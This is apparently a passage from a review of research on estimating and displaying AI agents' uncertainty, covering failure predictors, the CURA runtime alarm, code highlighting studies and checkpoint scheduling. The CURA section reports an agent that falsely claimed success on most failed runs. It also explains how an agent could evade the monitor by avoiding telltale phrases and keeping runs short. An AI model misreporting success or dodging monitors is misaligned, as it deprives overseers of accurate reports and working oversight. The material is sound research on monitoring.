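Each feature has a weight in $w$, $b$ sets the baseline, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. One version keeps all 48 features but keeps their weights small. The "reduced" version sets many weights to exactly zero, and it kept between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark. The researchers chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive. Neural networks trained on 100 to 400 runs had larger and less stable errors.

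HTC was tested on up to 500 runs from each of eight benchmarks. The agent could search the web and write Python code, but a run counted as a success if another model judged its final answer correct. The results here are for the reduced version of HTC with GPT-4.1, an older model.

| Benchmark | Content | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Single facts | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
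| HotpotQA | Facts from several documents | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions needing several inferences | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | Advanced knowledge in many subjects | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| HLE | Questions that are hard even for experts | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
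| GAIA | Assistant tasks with websites and files | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Ranking improved moderately. The best AUROC from simpler methods, such as averaging the token probabilities of the last step, was 0.70 on SimpleQA, 0.65 on GPQA and 0.63 on HLE. In one GAIA task, the agent answered 1.3 metres when the correct length was 1.8. The average token confidence in its last step was 0.93, but HTC gave the run a confidence of 0.28.

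HTC's largest gain in calibration, on HLE, is less impressive than it appears. Its ECE there was 0.03, compared with about 0.43 for recalibrated token probabilities. But those were recalibrated by temperature scaling, which cannot lower a high estimate below 50%, and the published scores imply that the agent answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. Stating 10% every time would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as HTC's. Platt scaling, which can shift all the estimates up or down, would have been a fairer comparison.

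The features also worked on new tasks if those tasks were similar enough. HTC trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than HTC trained on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 instead of 0.08. On GPQA, however, its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.30 and its AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.63. When HTC was trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on HLE, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.50, but its AUROC stayed at 0.64. It still ranked the runs as well as before, but its estimates of success were far too high. Recalibration could correct those estimates, but it could not restore the ranking accuracy lost on GPQA.

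Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on the other seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA's 165 tasks. Its ECE of 0.12 was the lowest of any method, but its Brier score of 0.245 was worse than the 0.233 of a version trained on GAIA. Always predicting the base rate scores no worse than 0.25, so the general version was at most slightly better than that.

Different features mattered for different tasks. On GPQA, the important ones were mostly those of the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA, steadiness and changes between steps mattered about as much as those did. On combined runs from seven benchmarks, the 48 features together had an AUROC of 0.84, and the five that describe only the size of the run had 0.78 on their own. The 0.84 is higher than the AUROC on any single benchmark, probably because HTC could identify which benchmark a run came from.

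HTC needs token probabilities and past runs with known outcomes. It can only score a finished run, since many of its features describe the last step. The researchers suggest training it on unfinished runs to give early warnings, but did not test this. Success here means a right answer, so the results may not carry over to agents that edit code or change a database.

### An alarm during the run

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tracked behaviour instead. CURA (Certified Runtime Alarms for Computer-Use Agents) monitors an agent that operates a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard, guided by screenshots. The agent, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and fully solved 290.

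Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and the provider's content filter stopped one. When the agent claimed success, it was right 80.7% of the time, almost the same as the base rate of 80.3%, so the claim carried practically no information. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it. This may be partly because its instructions reserved the command for unrecoverable errors and told it not to question an earlier check that the task was possible. Seven impossible tasks wrongly passed that check. On four of these, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but followed the check anyway.

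CURA adds no calls to a language model and doesn't need token probabilities, which in this test predicted failure no better than the length of the run. At each step it updates six signals:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step's duration, output, reasoning length and effect on the screen are, compared with similar steps in successful runs
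- how far the next screen differs from what successful runs would predict
- the number of tokens written
- how the agent's visits are spread over different screens
- how new the current screen is

CURA puts the signals on a common scale and adds them up, so that a higher total $S_t$ means a more suspicious step. A running sum $W_t$, known as CUSUM, then accumulates the evidence:

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+S_t-0.5)$$

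A normal step lowers the sum towards zero, so the effect of one odd step soon fades. If every step scores 2.5, the sum grows by 2 each time. The researchers used a threshold of 16.97 for a 10% false-alarm rate, so the alarm would sound at the ninth step.

CURA sets the alarm threshold using successful runs that it did not use to learn what is normal. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it gradually. At each level, a statistical test checks whether there is enough evidence that at most 10% of successful runs would trigger the alarm, and CURA keeps the last level that passes. This gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate on similar runs is at most 10%. The method needs no failed runs, which helps a team whose agent rarely fails. But unlike KnowNo's guarantee for robot plans, this one covers only false alarms and does not guarantee that CURA will catch any failures.

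| Permitted false-alarm rate | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Median warning before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 of 290 | 20 of 71 | 42 steps |
| 10% | 19 of 290 | 30 of 71 | 31 steps |
| 20% | 46 of 290 | 43 of 71 | 19 steps |

At the 10% setting, 30 of the 49 alarms were for runs that failed. When the researchers repeatedly set aside some successful runs for testing, the average false-alarm rate was 5.6% and CURA caught 41% of failures, so the results hold up on new runs of the same kind.

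The 31-step warning applies only to the failures CURA caught, which tended to be long. Half of all failed runs lasted 23 steps or fewer, too short for such a warning. The steps are also counted to the end of the run, not to the last moment when someone could have prevented the damage. The figure doesn't show whether anyone can rescue a run after an alarm.

Failed runs were longer, so an alarm based on length alone is a strong baseline. After a run had ended, CURA's signals had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for total token count, a difference that was not statistically significant. During the run, with the false-alarm limit at 10%, CURA caught 41% of failures, while a token-based alarm and one that sounded at step 40 each caught 34%. With 71 failures, that is a difference of about five runs. At a 20% limit, CURA's advantage was larger, at 56% against 38% for tokens and 47% for steps,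 but at 5% the token alarm caught slightly more failures than CURA.

### Where the alarm stays silent

CURA detects failures best when an agent struggles visibly. It caught 17 of the 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, but only two of the nine in the browser and none of the five in the document editor and media player. In most of the failures it missed, the agent finished quickly, repeated little and confidently reported success.

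The alarm is also specific to one agent. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the planning model with a stronger one, the AUROC fell to 0.72 and the false-alarm rate tripled, so the threshold would need to be reset using new successful runs. When they refitted the signals for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, length alone had an AUROC of 0.78, and adding the other signals lowered it slightly. That agent solved fewer than a third of the tasks, which left few examples of normal behaviour to learn from.

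An agent could evade the monitor by avoiding the telltale phrases and keeping its runs short. The researchers tested only agents with no incentive to evade it. They advise against ever training an agent on the alarm's output, because the agent might learn to hide signs of trouble rather than avoid trouble.

Some failures leave no sign in the agent's behaviour. In one document-editing task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that rested on wrong assumptions about style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content in the plan, the same agent scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. An agent that writes the faulty login patch, runs the tests and sees them pass would also show no sign of failure.

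## Displaying uncertainty about code, and what programmers do with it

An estimate of whether code will work is useful only if it changes what someone does. Suppose an estimator gives the login patch a 40% chance of doing what the developer wanted. The coding tool could show her that number or convey the same uncertainty in other ways.

### What a display can show

An uncertainty display can apply to a single token, a line, a file or the whole task. It can use a number, a colour, words or a list of alternatives, with or without a reason.

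| Display | What the developer might see |
|---|---|
| Token, colour | The command that converts the typed username to lower case has a red background |
| Line, colour | A yellow mark beside that line |
| Whole task, number | "40% likely to do what you asked" |
| Alternatives | "Convert the typed name" or "Ignore case in both names" |
| Reason | "This assumes that every stored username is in lower case" |

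The coloured token shows the developer where to look, but she still has to work out what might be wrong there. She can use the number to decide whether to review the patch, but not where to start. If she sees the reason, she can search the database for usernames with capital letters.

A colour also doesn't specify what counts as success. A red token could mean that the model nearly wrote something else, that a programmer would probably change the token, or that the code will probably fail its tests. Most of the experiments on generated code have highlighted tokens. OpenAI's playground, a website for trying out its models, had an option to colour tokens by probability.

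### Why programmers found token highlights confusing

In *Perfection Not Required?*, an early interview study of the idea, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021) showed 11 IBM software engineers a program that an AI system had translated from Java to Python. The engineers first saw the plain translation, then a version with low-confidence tokens in red, and finally a version that also offered alternative translations for some of these tokens.

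The red tokens puzzled many of them. They asked why the model was unsure about a bracket, a quotation mark or a comma. One engineer said he would have written a highlighted line "with 100% confidence". Many assumed that the translator followed fixed rules, in which case doubt about a correct line makes little sense.

The alternatives cleared up much of the confusion, because the engineers could see that the model had been choosing between several ways to write the same thing. Two engineers also found a real error in the translation by comparing it with an alternative. Several liked the idea of using highlights as a checklist for reviewing a large program. These were reactions to a prototype, so they can't show whether highlights help people correct code.

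### An experiment with two kinds of highlights

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that directly in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. They recruited 30 employees of a large American technology company, all with some Python experience. Each participant corrected code that Codex, an OpenAI model, had written in 2022 for three short exercises. Participants had up to 10 minutes per exercise and could run tests at any time.

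The generated code for all three exercises was flawed. The code to write a number in base 7 added an extra zero to every result. The code to find the most common word in a paragraph had two small errors. The code to check whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5 had mostly sound logic, but it was full of syntax that doesn't exist in Python.

Each participant worked once with no highlights, once with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below 0.694, and once with highlights on tokens that the researchers' "edit model" predicted programmers were likely to change. The researchers randomly assigned the displays to the exercises and chose the thresholds so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

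| Average result | No highlights | Generation probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that survived | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens that survived | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Usefulness of highlights, 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

A token "survived" if the participant did not edit it, delete it or turn it into a comment.

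Highlighting improbable tokens brought no measurable benefit. Participants were about a minute faster when the highlights came from the edit model instead, a statistically significant difference. Compared with no highlights, the edit model's highlights saved 40 seconds, which narrowly missed significance. Test scores did not differ significantly either, although with 30 participants a real improvement of 12 percentage points could easily go undetected.

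The time limit probably hid part of the difference in speed. Participants ran out of time in 70% of the exercises with no highlights or with generation probabilities, and in 44% of those with the edit model. The averages count each of these attempts as 10 minutes, however much longer the participant would have needed.

The survival rates of 73.9% and 35.3% exaggerate how much the highlights influenced people, because the edit model selected tokens that programmers tend to change anyway. It is fairer to compare how often participants changed the same tokens with and without highlights. The edit model's highlights did attract extra edits. Participants changed about 65 of every 100 tokens it chose when those tokens were highlighted, and about 46 when they weren't. They largely ignored highlights based on generation probability, changing about 26 of every 100 such tokens with highlights and 23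 without.

Participants had good reason to ignore the highlights on improbable tokens. These tokens were often at the start of a function, in a comparison or in a new variable name, and in the base-7 exercise the highlighted code was correct. One participant remembered the highlights as "noise" and paid them no attention.

### An edit model that nearly knew the answers

The edit model's success needs a large caveat, because its highlights came from other programmers' corrections of the same generated code. Nine programmers made these corrections before the experiment, six on each exercise. A token's "probability" of being edited was the share of those six who had changed it, and the model highlighted every token that at least four had changed.

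The highlights were therefore close to an answer key. In the base-7 exercise, the only highlighted token was an extra zero, and deleting it made the code pass all the tests. In the word-counting exercise, the highlights marked exactly the two errors. A tool used on new code has no earlier corrections of that code to copy.

The experiment is best read as a test of what very accurate highlights could achieve. Participants rated even these as only about neutral for usefulness, and the gain in correctness remains unproven. They complained that they couldn't tell from a highlight whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the whole line.

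Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general edit model on the records that makers of coding tools already collect of how programmers change suggested code. The edit model would need more information than the code-generating model's probabilities, which barely predicted whether developers kept completions in JetBrains editors. It would also learn from edits made for style, and could not learn about mistakes that programmers overlook.

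Highlights also can't mark missing code. The base-7 program also failed in one special case that the tests did not cover. Some participants in every group missed this, including three of the nine who had the edit model's highlights. Those three submitted their work after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes for people who missed it with the other two displays. These groups are tiny, but their times fit with interviews in which several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

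The login patch has the same kind of flaw, because it omits the step that converts the stored usernames. A developer who saw no highlights, or only one on a variable name, might approve the patch sooner than she would have without the display.

Microsoft's design guidance page *Visual uncertainty highlighting* presents the edit-model highlights as an example of a technique that could reduce overreliance, which means accepting incorrect AI output. It also warns that such techniques can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users. Vasconcelos and colleagues say their highlights have not yet been shown to reduce overreliance.

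### Adding alternatives and explanations

A later tool addresses both the clutter and the missing explanations. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HiLDe*, describe a code completion assistant that highlights only the choices likely to matter. It works in four steps:

1. One model writes the code and records the most probable alternatives to each token.
2. For each alternative, the same model writes out how the line would look.
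3. A second model explains the difference, classes it as significant, minor or incorrect, and rates its importance from 0 to 1.
4. The assistant adjusts the probabilities of the alternatives by importance and highlights the tokens where the adjusted entropy is high.

This scheme gives little weight to a choice between two variable names, even if the model assigned both names equal probability, and much more to a choice between two ways of protecting passwords. The programmer can open a list of alternatives at a highlighted token, read how each one differs, and select one. The assistant then rewrites the rest of the code to fit.

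Anaya González and colleagues tested HiLDe with 18 people, mostly students, who had little experience writing secure code. Each person did two programming tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant used the same model and offered up to five complete versions of the code, but no highlights or explanations. The researchers chose tasks that often lead models to write vulnerable code, but the instructions didn't mention security.

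Participants' code had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe, 31% fewer than the 3.89 with the ordinary assistant. Every password program written with the ordinary assistant used an insecure method to scramble the stored passwords. Participants made 42 deliberate security repairs, 71% of them with HiLDe. They considered a suggestion for an average of 76 seconds before accepting it with HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant.

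This is evidence that a display can change the code people produce, but it doesn't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty. HiLDe's explanations often explicitly described one option as more secure, so a tool that gave the same security advice without highlights might have worked as well.

HiLDe's alternatives also led some people to fix a vulnerability only partly. One task required the program to open files only inside a particular folder. Participants often chose an alternative that blocked one way of escaping the folder but still allowed escape through links to files elsewhere. Nobody using HiLDe fixed this second problem, while one participant with the ordinary assistant did so after reading the documentation. People's confidence in their solutions was almost the same with both assistants (4.4 and 4.5 out of 5), although most of the vulnerabilities remained.

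The ordinary assistant's results suggest that alternatives need explanations. Many participants found its versions too similar or couldn't tell which was best. Five participants saw the same pattern in several versions and concluded that it must be the standard or correct approach. Confidence estimates based on repeated samples have the same weakness, since they also take agreement between versions as a sign of correctness.

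Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) also varied the number of alternatives in *Better Together?*, but showed no confidence information. They gave 32 engineers either one or five AI translations of a Java program and found that the number of translations affected how the engineers worked more than the quality of the translations did. Showing alternatives therefore has its own effect, so when an experiment adds both alternatives and highlights, researchers can't attribute the result to the highlights alone.

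### What developers say they want

After the exercises, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants pictures of other designs. Most disliked a single score for the whole piece of code because it would not help them find an error. Almost all rejected exact percentages for individual tokens. Several liked darker and lighter shades, which could help them decide what to check first, and some wanted highlights on lines or blocks instead of tokens. Participants preferred not to see a suggestion at all if the model's uncertainty was very high.

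Koohestani and colleagues explored similar questions in a design study alongside their analysis of JetBrains data. In sketching sessions, three professional designers recommended familiar visual signals, little clutter, and a clear next step for the user. The researchers then interviewed five developers, who wanted signals in the editor that covered several lines at a time. The developers preferred explanations to scores, which they said were not enough to decide whether to accept code. All five wanted to set the warning threshold themselves.

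The researchers used these answers to make two mock-ups, which they showed to 153 professional developers in a survey. The first showed an autocomplete suggestion with a yellow signal, and hovering over the signal displayed a message advising the developer to review the suggestion. The second showed a longer piece of code that the developer had requested, with the lines of medium reliability highlighted in yellow.

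| Survey result | Autocomplete signal | Highlighted lines |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, median out of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect on trust, median out of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Disruption of work, median out of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred design | 55 people (37.2%) | 76 people (51.4%) |

Another 17 people (11.5%) wanted neither design. The median ratings suggest mild interest, and Koohestani and colleagues describe reliability signals as a supplementary feature that developers don't consider essential.

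They conclude that developers prefer colours to numbers. The survey alone can't support this, because both mock-ups used colour and neither showed a number. The main evidence comes from the designers and the five interviews, and participants in the earlier experiment also disliked numbers.

A preference for a mock-up also doesn't show that the finished display would improve anyone's decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants thought a menu of alternative tokens would be unhelpful because typing a correction is faster. But people using HiLDe made 91% of their deliberate security repairs by choosing from such a menu. The designs differed, since HiLDe gave explanations and offered choices more important than whether to add a missing colon. Still, the contrast is a reason to test how people use a working display before relying on their opinions of a mock-up.

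### When more detail leads to more agreement

Most of these designs are based on the assumption that more detailed information about uncertainty helps people decide what to doubt. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this assumption outside programming. They randomly assigned 192 people, none of whom had a medical job, to one of four displays. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI system that was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could also follow links in the AI's answer or search the web.

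One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and the fourth saw improbable words shaded red.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
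| Words | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, even when it was wrong and a warning should have made them agree less. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% for correct answers and from 52% to 57% for wrong ones. Because half the answers were wrong, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out.

One possible explanation is that people read the unshaded words as endorsed, as some programmers did with unhighlighted code. The study didn't test this.

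The scores for reasoning steps did not increase agreement, but people who saw them followed links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that people will check the AI's stated uncertainty instead of the facts. But many of the searches people skipped may have been unnecessary, since those with this display searched on 16% of the questions the AI had answered correctly and 34% of those it had got wrong.

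The study compared complete designs, which differed in more than level of detail. The word display used token probabilities, the other two used verbalised confidence, and each had its own visual style. The researchers left the estimates uncalibrated, as they often are in real systems. They also caution that coding differs from answering yes-or-no questions. A programmer can run the code and edit part of it, so a well-placed highlight could lead to a correction that has no equivalent in the medical task.

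### Reasons can make people wrongly confident

The engineers, the interviewed developers and the participants in the highlighting experiment all asked for reasons. But a reason helps only if it is sound, and people may not be able to tell whether it is. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-generated assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. An assertion for the login patch might be that every username in the database is in lower case.

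Participants judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, which is about chance. They were similarly confident in both cases. Some assertions came with natural-language explanations, and low-quality ones cut the odds of a correct judgement by about 42% while raising participants' confidence.

The explanations described what the code did, not why the model was uncertain, so the result may not fully apply to reasons given in warnings. But a model that misunderstands a program can also give the wrong reason for its uncertainty. If the agent flagged the login patch because "the database may respond slowly", the developer might check the database's speed, find no problem and approve the faulty patch with more confidence than before.

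### Confidence cards for pull requests

When an agent submits a pull request, a reviewer must judge a whole set of changes at once. Token highlights help less here, because the main question may be whether the project should adopt the change at all. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers created with Claude Code in early 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of pull requests that the same developers wrote without the agent. Rejections were mainly due to project circumstances, such as a better solution elsewhere or a change too large to review, and less often to faults in the code.

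A single rating would hide this distinction, and it would be hard to interpret when a pull request does several things. In a sample of the merged pull requests, 40% of those written with Claude Code had more than one purpose, such as fixing a bug and adding tests, compared with 12% of the others. A rating of 70% could mean that every part is fairly likely to work, or that the tests are sound and the bug fix is doubtful.

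The same researchers propose that agents attach a "confidence card" to a pull request, listing the plan, the key assumptions, the alternatives considered and the known edge cases. A card for the login patch could look like this:

| Part of the card | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Convert the typed username to lower case before looking up the account |
| Key assumption | Every stored username is already in lower case |
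| Alternative considered | Ignore case when comparing usernames in the database |
| Known edge case | Two customers whose usernames differ only in their capital letters |

The card does not need a number, despite its name. Its advantage is that a reviewer can check each entry. Searching the database would show that the key assumption is false, and the developer could then choose the alternative or ask for a different patch.

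There is some evidence that reviewers want this kind of information. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed all automated checks. For all eight types of change in the survey, they were less willing when AI had written it. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. Even for added tests, 81 rated the AI-written version lower and 39 rated it higher.

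These are again stated preferences, and the confidence card is a proposal that its designers have not tested. The agent also writes the card itself, so the card could contain the same kinds of false or unsupported claims as the reports Yang and colleagues checked. It might list an alternative the agent never considered. It might also omit an assumption the agent didn't notice it was making, and the agent that wrote the login patch might well have left the "key assumption" entry blank for that reason.

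A trial could take a set of pull requests, some with known faults, and attach cards to a random subset. It would need to measure how many faulty changes reviewers approve, how many sound ones they reject and how long they take. It should also include some cards that omit an assumption or state a false one, since reviewers who trust a neat list may look less carefully for problems that are not on it.

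## Choosing when to interrupt the user or correct the agent

Reading a patch or a confidence card takes a developer's time, and she may have twenty waiting. Whether a check is worth her time depends on how likely the work is to fail, how much harm a failure would do, and how often the check would catch it.

### When a check pays

Let $p$ be the chance that the work fails, $q$ the chance that a check catches a failure, $L$ the loss from a failure that nobody catches, and $c$ the cost of the check. On average the check averts a loss of $p\,q\,L$, so it pays when

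$$p\,q\,L>c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{q\,L}$$

Suppose that checking a login patch takes 3 minutes and catches 60% of failures, and that an uncaught failure loses 40 minutes. If the patch has probability $p$ of failing, the expected time lost is $40p$ minutes without a check and $3+16p$ minutes with one, because 40% of failures still get through. Checking therefore saves time on average when $p$ is above 3/(0.6 × 40), or 12.5%.

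| True chance of failure | Expected cost without a check | Expected cost with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.2 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| 12.5% | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 35% | 14 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| 65% | 26 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Now suppose the agent reports an 8% chance of failure for every patch when the true chance is 65%. A developer who follows the rule never checks, so she loses an average of 26 minutes per patch instead of the 13.4 she would lose with checks. These figures leave out the time it takes to repair a failure that she catches. If a repair takes 10 minutes, catching a failure saves 30 minutes instead of 40, the threshold rises to 16.7%, and the average loss with checks rises to 17.3 minutes.

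Overconfidence causes this damage only when it lowers the estimated chance of failure below the threshold for a check. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, 65% of GPT-5.2-Codex's patches failed, while the average estimate from reviews was a 27% chance of failure. That estimate is far too low, but a patch with that rating would still be checked. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate before a run was about a 1% chance of failure, but 78% of its runs failed.

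A team that knows its agent fails 65% of the time can check everything without estimating the risk of each piece of work. Estimates that rank the work become useful when some of it falls below the risk threshold for checking. Suppose half the patches have a 5% chance of failure and half have a 45% chance. The average time spent per patch is 10 minutes if the team checks none, 7 if it checks all, and 6.1 if it checks only the riskier half. Checking every patch therefore saves 3 minutes per patch, and using good estimates to skip the safer half saves another 0.9.

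The 60% catch rate may be too high. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) did look through a detailed list of an agent's steps and still overlooked small but important errors in it. If a 3-minute check catches only 20% of failures, the failure rate above which checking saves time rises to 37.5%. At a 65% failure rate, the developer then loses an average of 23.8 minutes per patch with the check, barely less than the 26 minutes without it.

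The catch rate also depends on effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this by letting a worker choose how thoroughly to verify. More effort detects more errors but is more burdensome. Suppose a 1-minute glance at the patch catches 30% of failures and the full 3 minutes catch 60%. The glance is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 8.3%. The two extra minutes catch another 30%, so they are worthwhile only above 16.7%. The developer should skip the safest patches, glance at those in between and spend the full 3 minutes on the rest.

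### Doing nothing, asking or acting

The rule goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which used expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, to decide when software should act on a user's behalf. His example, Microsoft's LookOut, read an incoming email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

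Suppose that doing nothing wastes 5 minutes if the user wanted the appointment, an unwanted appointment wastes 4 minutes, and a question always takes 1 minute. If $p$ is the chance that the user wants the appointment, the expected time lost is $5p$ minutes for doing nothing, $4(1-p)$ for acting and 1 for asking. LookOut should do nothing when $p$ is below 20%, ask between 20% and 75%, and act above 75%.

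These thresholds depend on the user's situation. If she is concentrating on something else and a question takes up 2 minutes of her time, asking is best only between 40% and 50%. Above about 2.2 minutes, asking is never best. The conformal thresholds that determined when a robot asked about a bowl instead start from a tolerable failure rate and don't account for the time a question takes.

LookOut's probability was about what the user wanted. The same calculation suits a coding agent that can't tell which of two login errors the developer meant, but not one that doesn't have the skill to fix the error.

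A question can be less disruptive if the agent waits to ask it. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long emails before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with them. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013), also from Microsoft Research, weighs the disruption of interrupting someone against the harm of delivering an alert late. A coding agent could likewise hold a question until the developer finishes what she is doing, if it has other work that doesn't depend on the answer.

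Current coding agents seldom ask for clarification. In the real sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed, Claude Code stopped to ask on about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it on 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and they objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of their prompts. Asking first might have prevented some of those corrections, but the counts aren't enough to tell how many, and users may also object to bugs that no question would have prevented.

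### Placing checks in a long task

With a single patch, the only decision is whether to check. In a long task the agent also has to choose when to stop for a checkpoint. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each, such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most of them followed the same pattern:

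1. They confirmed whether the result looked right.
2. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one.
3. They corrected the agent by explaining the mistake.
4. The agent redid the work from that step onwards.

Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One said he would rather do the job himself than check every step.

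The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise total time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and the next checkpoint comes after step $j$. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected remaining time is

$$T[i,j]=t_{\text{confirm}}+P_{ij}\,T^*(j)+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}F_{im}\Big((m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{correct}}+(j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}}+T^*(m-1)\Big)$$

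Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that every step from $i+1$ to $j$ is right, $F_{im}$ is the chance that the first error is at step $m$, and $T^*(j)$ is the shortest expected time from step $j$ onwards. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step because it takes the same time under any schedule. A program works backwards from the last step, finding the best next checkpoint from each position.

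A rougher calculation shows what drives the answer. If the user checks every $k$ steps, confirmation costs $t_{\text{confirm}}/k$ per step. If each step has a small chance $e$ of going wrong, an error means inspecting and redoing about half of the $k$ steps. The total is lowest at about

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2\,t_{\text{confirm}}}{e\,(t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{redo}})}}$$

For a simulated image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues assumed 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to inspect a step, 10 seconds to redo a step, and a 9% error rate. These assumptions give a checkpoint about every four steps. With a 1% error rate, it would be about every twelve steps.

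In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived an exact formula for the best interval between checks when an agent returns to its last checkpoint after an error. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, their forecasts from earlier data correctly identified the best interval at every price of verification they tried. A program did the checking in those tests, so the result doesn't cover checks by a person who might miss something.

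The next table compares two schedules for a 12-step task, using the image-editing times. It counts the time spent confirming, diagnosing and redoing, and assumes at most one error.

| Where the error is | One check at the end | Checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 136 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Step 12 | 66 seconds | 62 seconds |
| No error | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |

Intermediate checks save a lot of work when the agent makes a mistake early, because otherwise it builds more steps on that mistake. They save little when the mistake comes late, and they only add time when the agent makes no mistakes.

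### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The single check was the only baseline, chosen because most current agents work that way.

The model's checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, while tasks with a late error took 4.5% longer. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the model's checkpoints and seven preferred the single check.

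The model's schedule assumed that the agent had a fixed chance of getting each step right: 87.5% in the 8-step shopping task, 91% in the 12-step image task and 93% in the 16-step game. At those rates, only about a third of runs would be free of errors. The model can accept a different rate for each step, but someone has to estimate those rates, and using an overconfident agent's own estimates would produce too few checkpoints. In the researchers' simulations, an agent that was right 99% of the time on each of 16 steps needed only the check at the end.

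The model also assumes that a check always reveals an error, but in five of the 40 trials with commercial agents, participants failed to identify one. Sometimes it was unclear what counted as an error, as when an agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

The 36-second saving applies to runs that go wrong, because every pair of trials in the comparison contained an error. Each person's one error-free trial was separate. If a third of runs had no error and the extra checks added 20 seconds to each of those, as in the 12-step example, the average saving would be about 17 seconds.

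The comparison doesn't show whether the exact placement of the checkpoints mattered, because it didn't include a simple schedule, such as a checkpoint every fourth step. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than random checkpoints at the best frequency, so most of the benefit may come from having roughly the right number of checkpoints.

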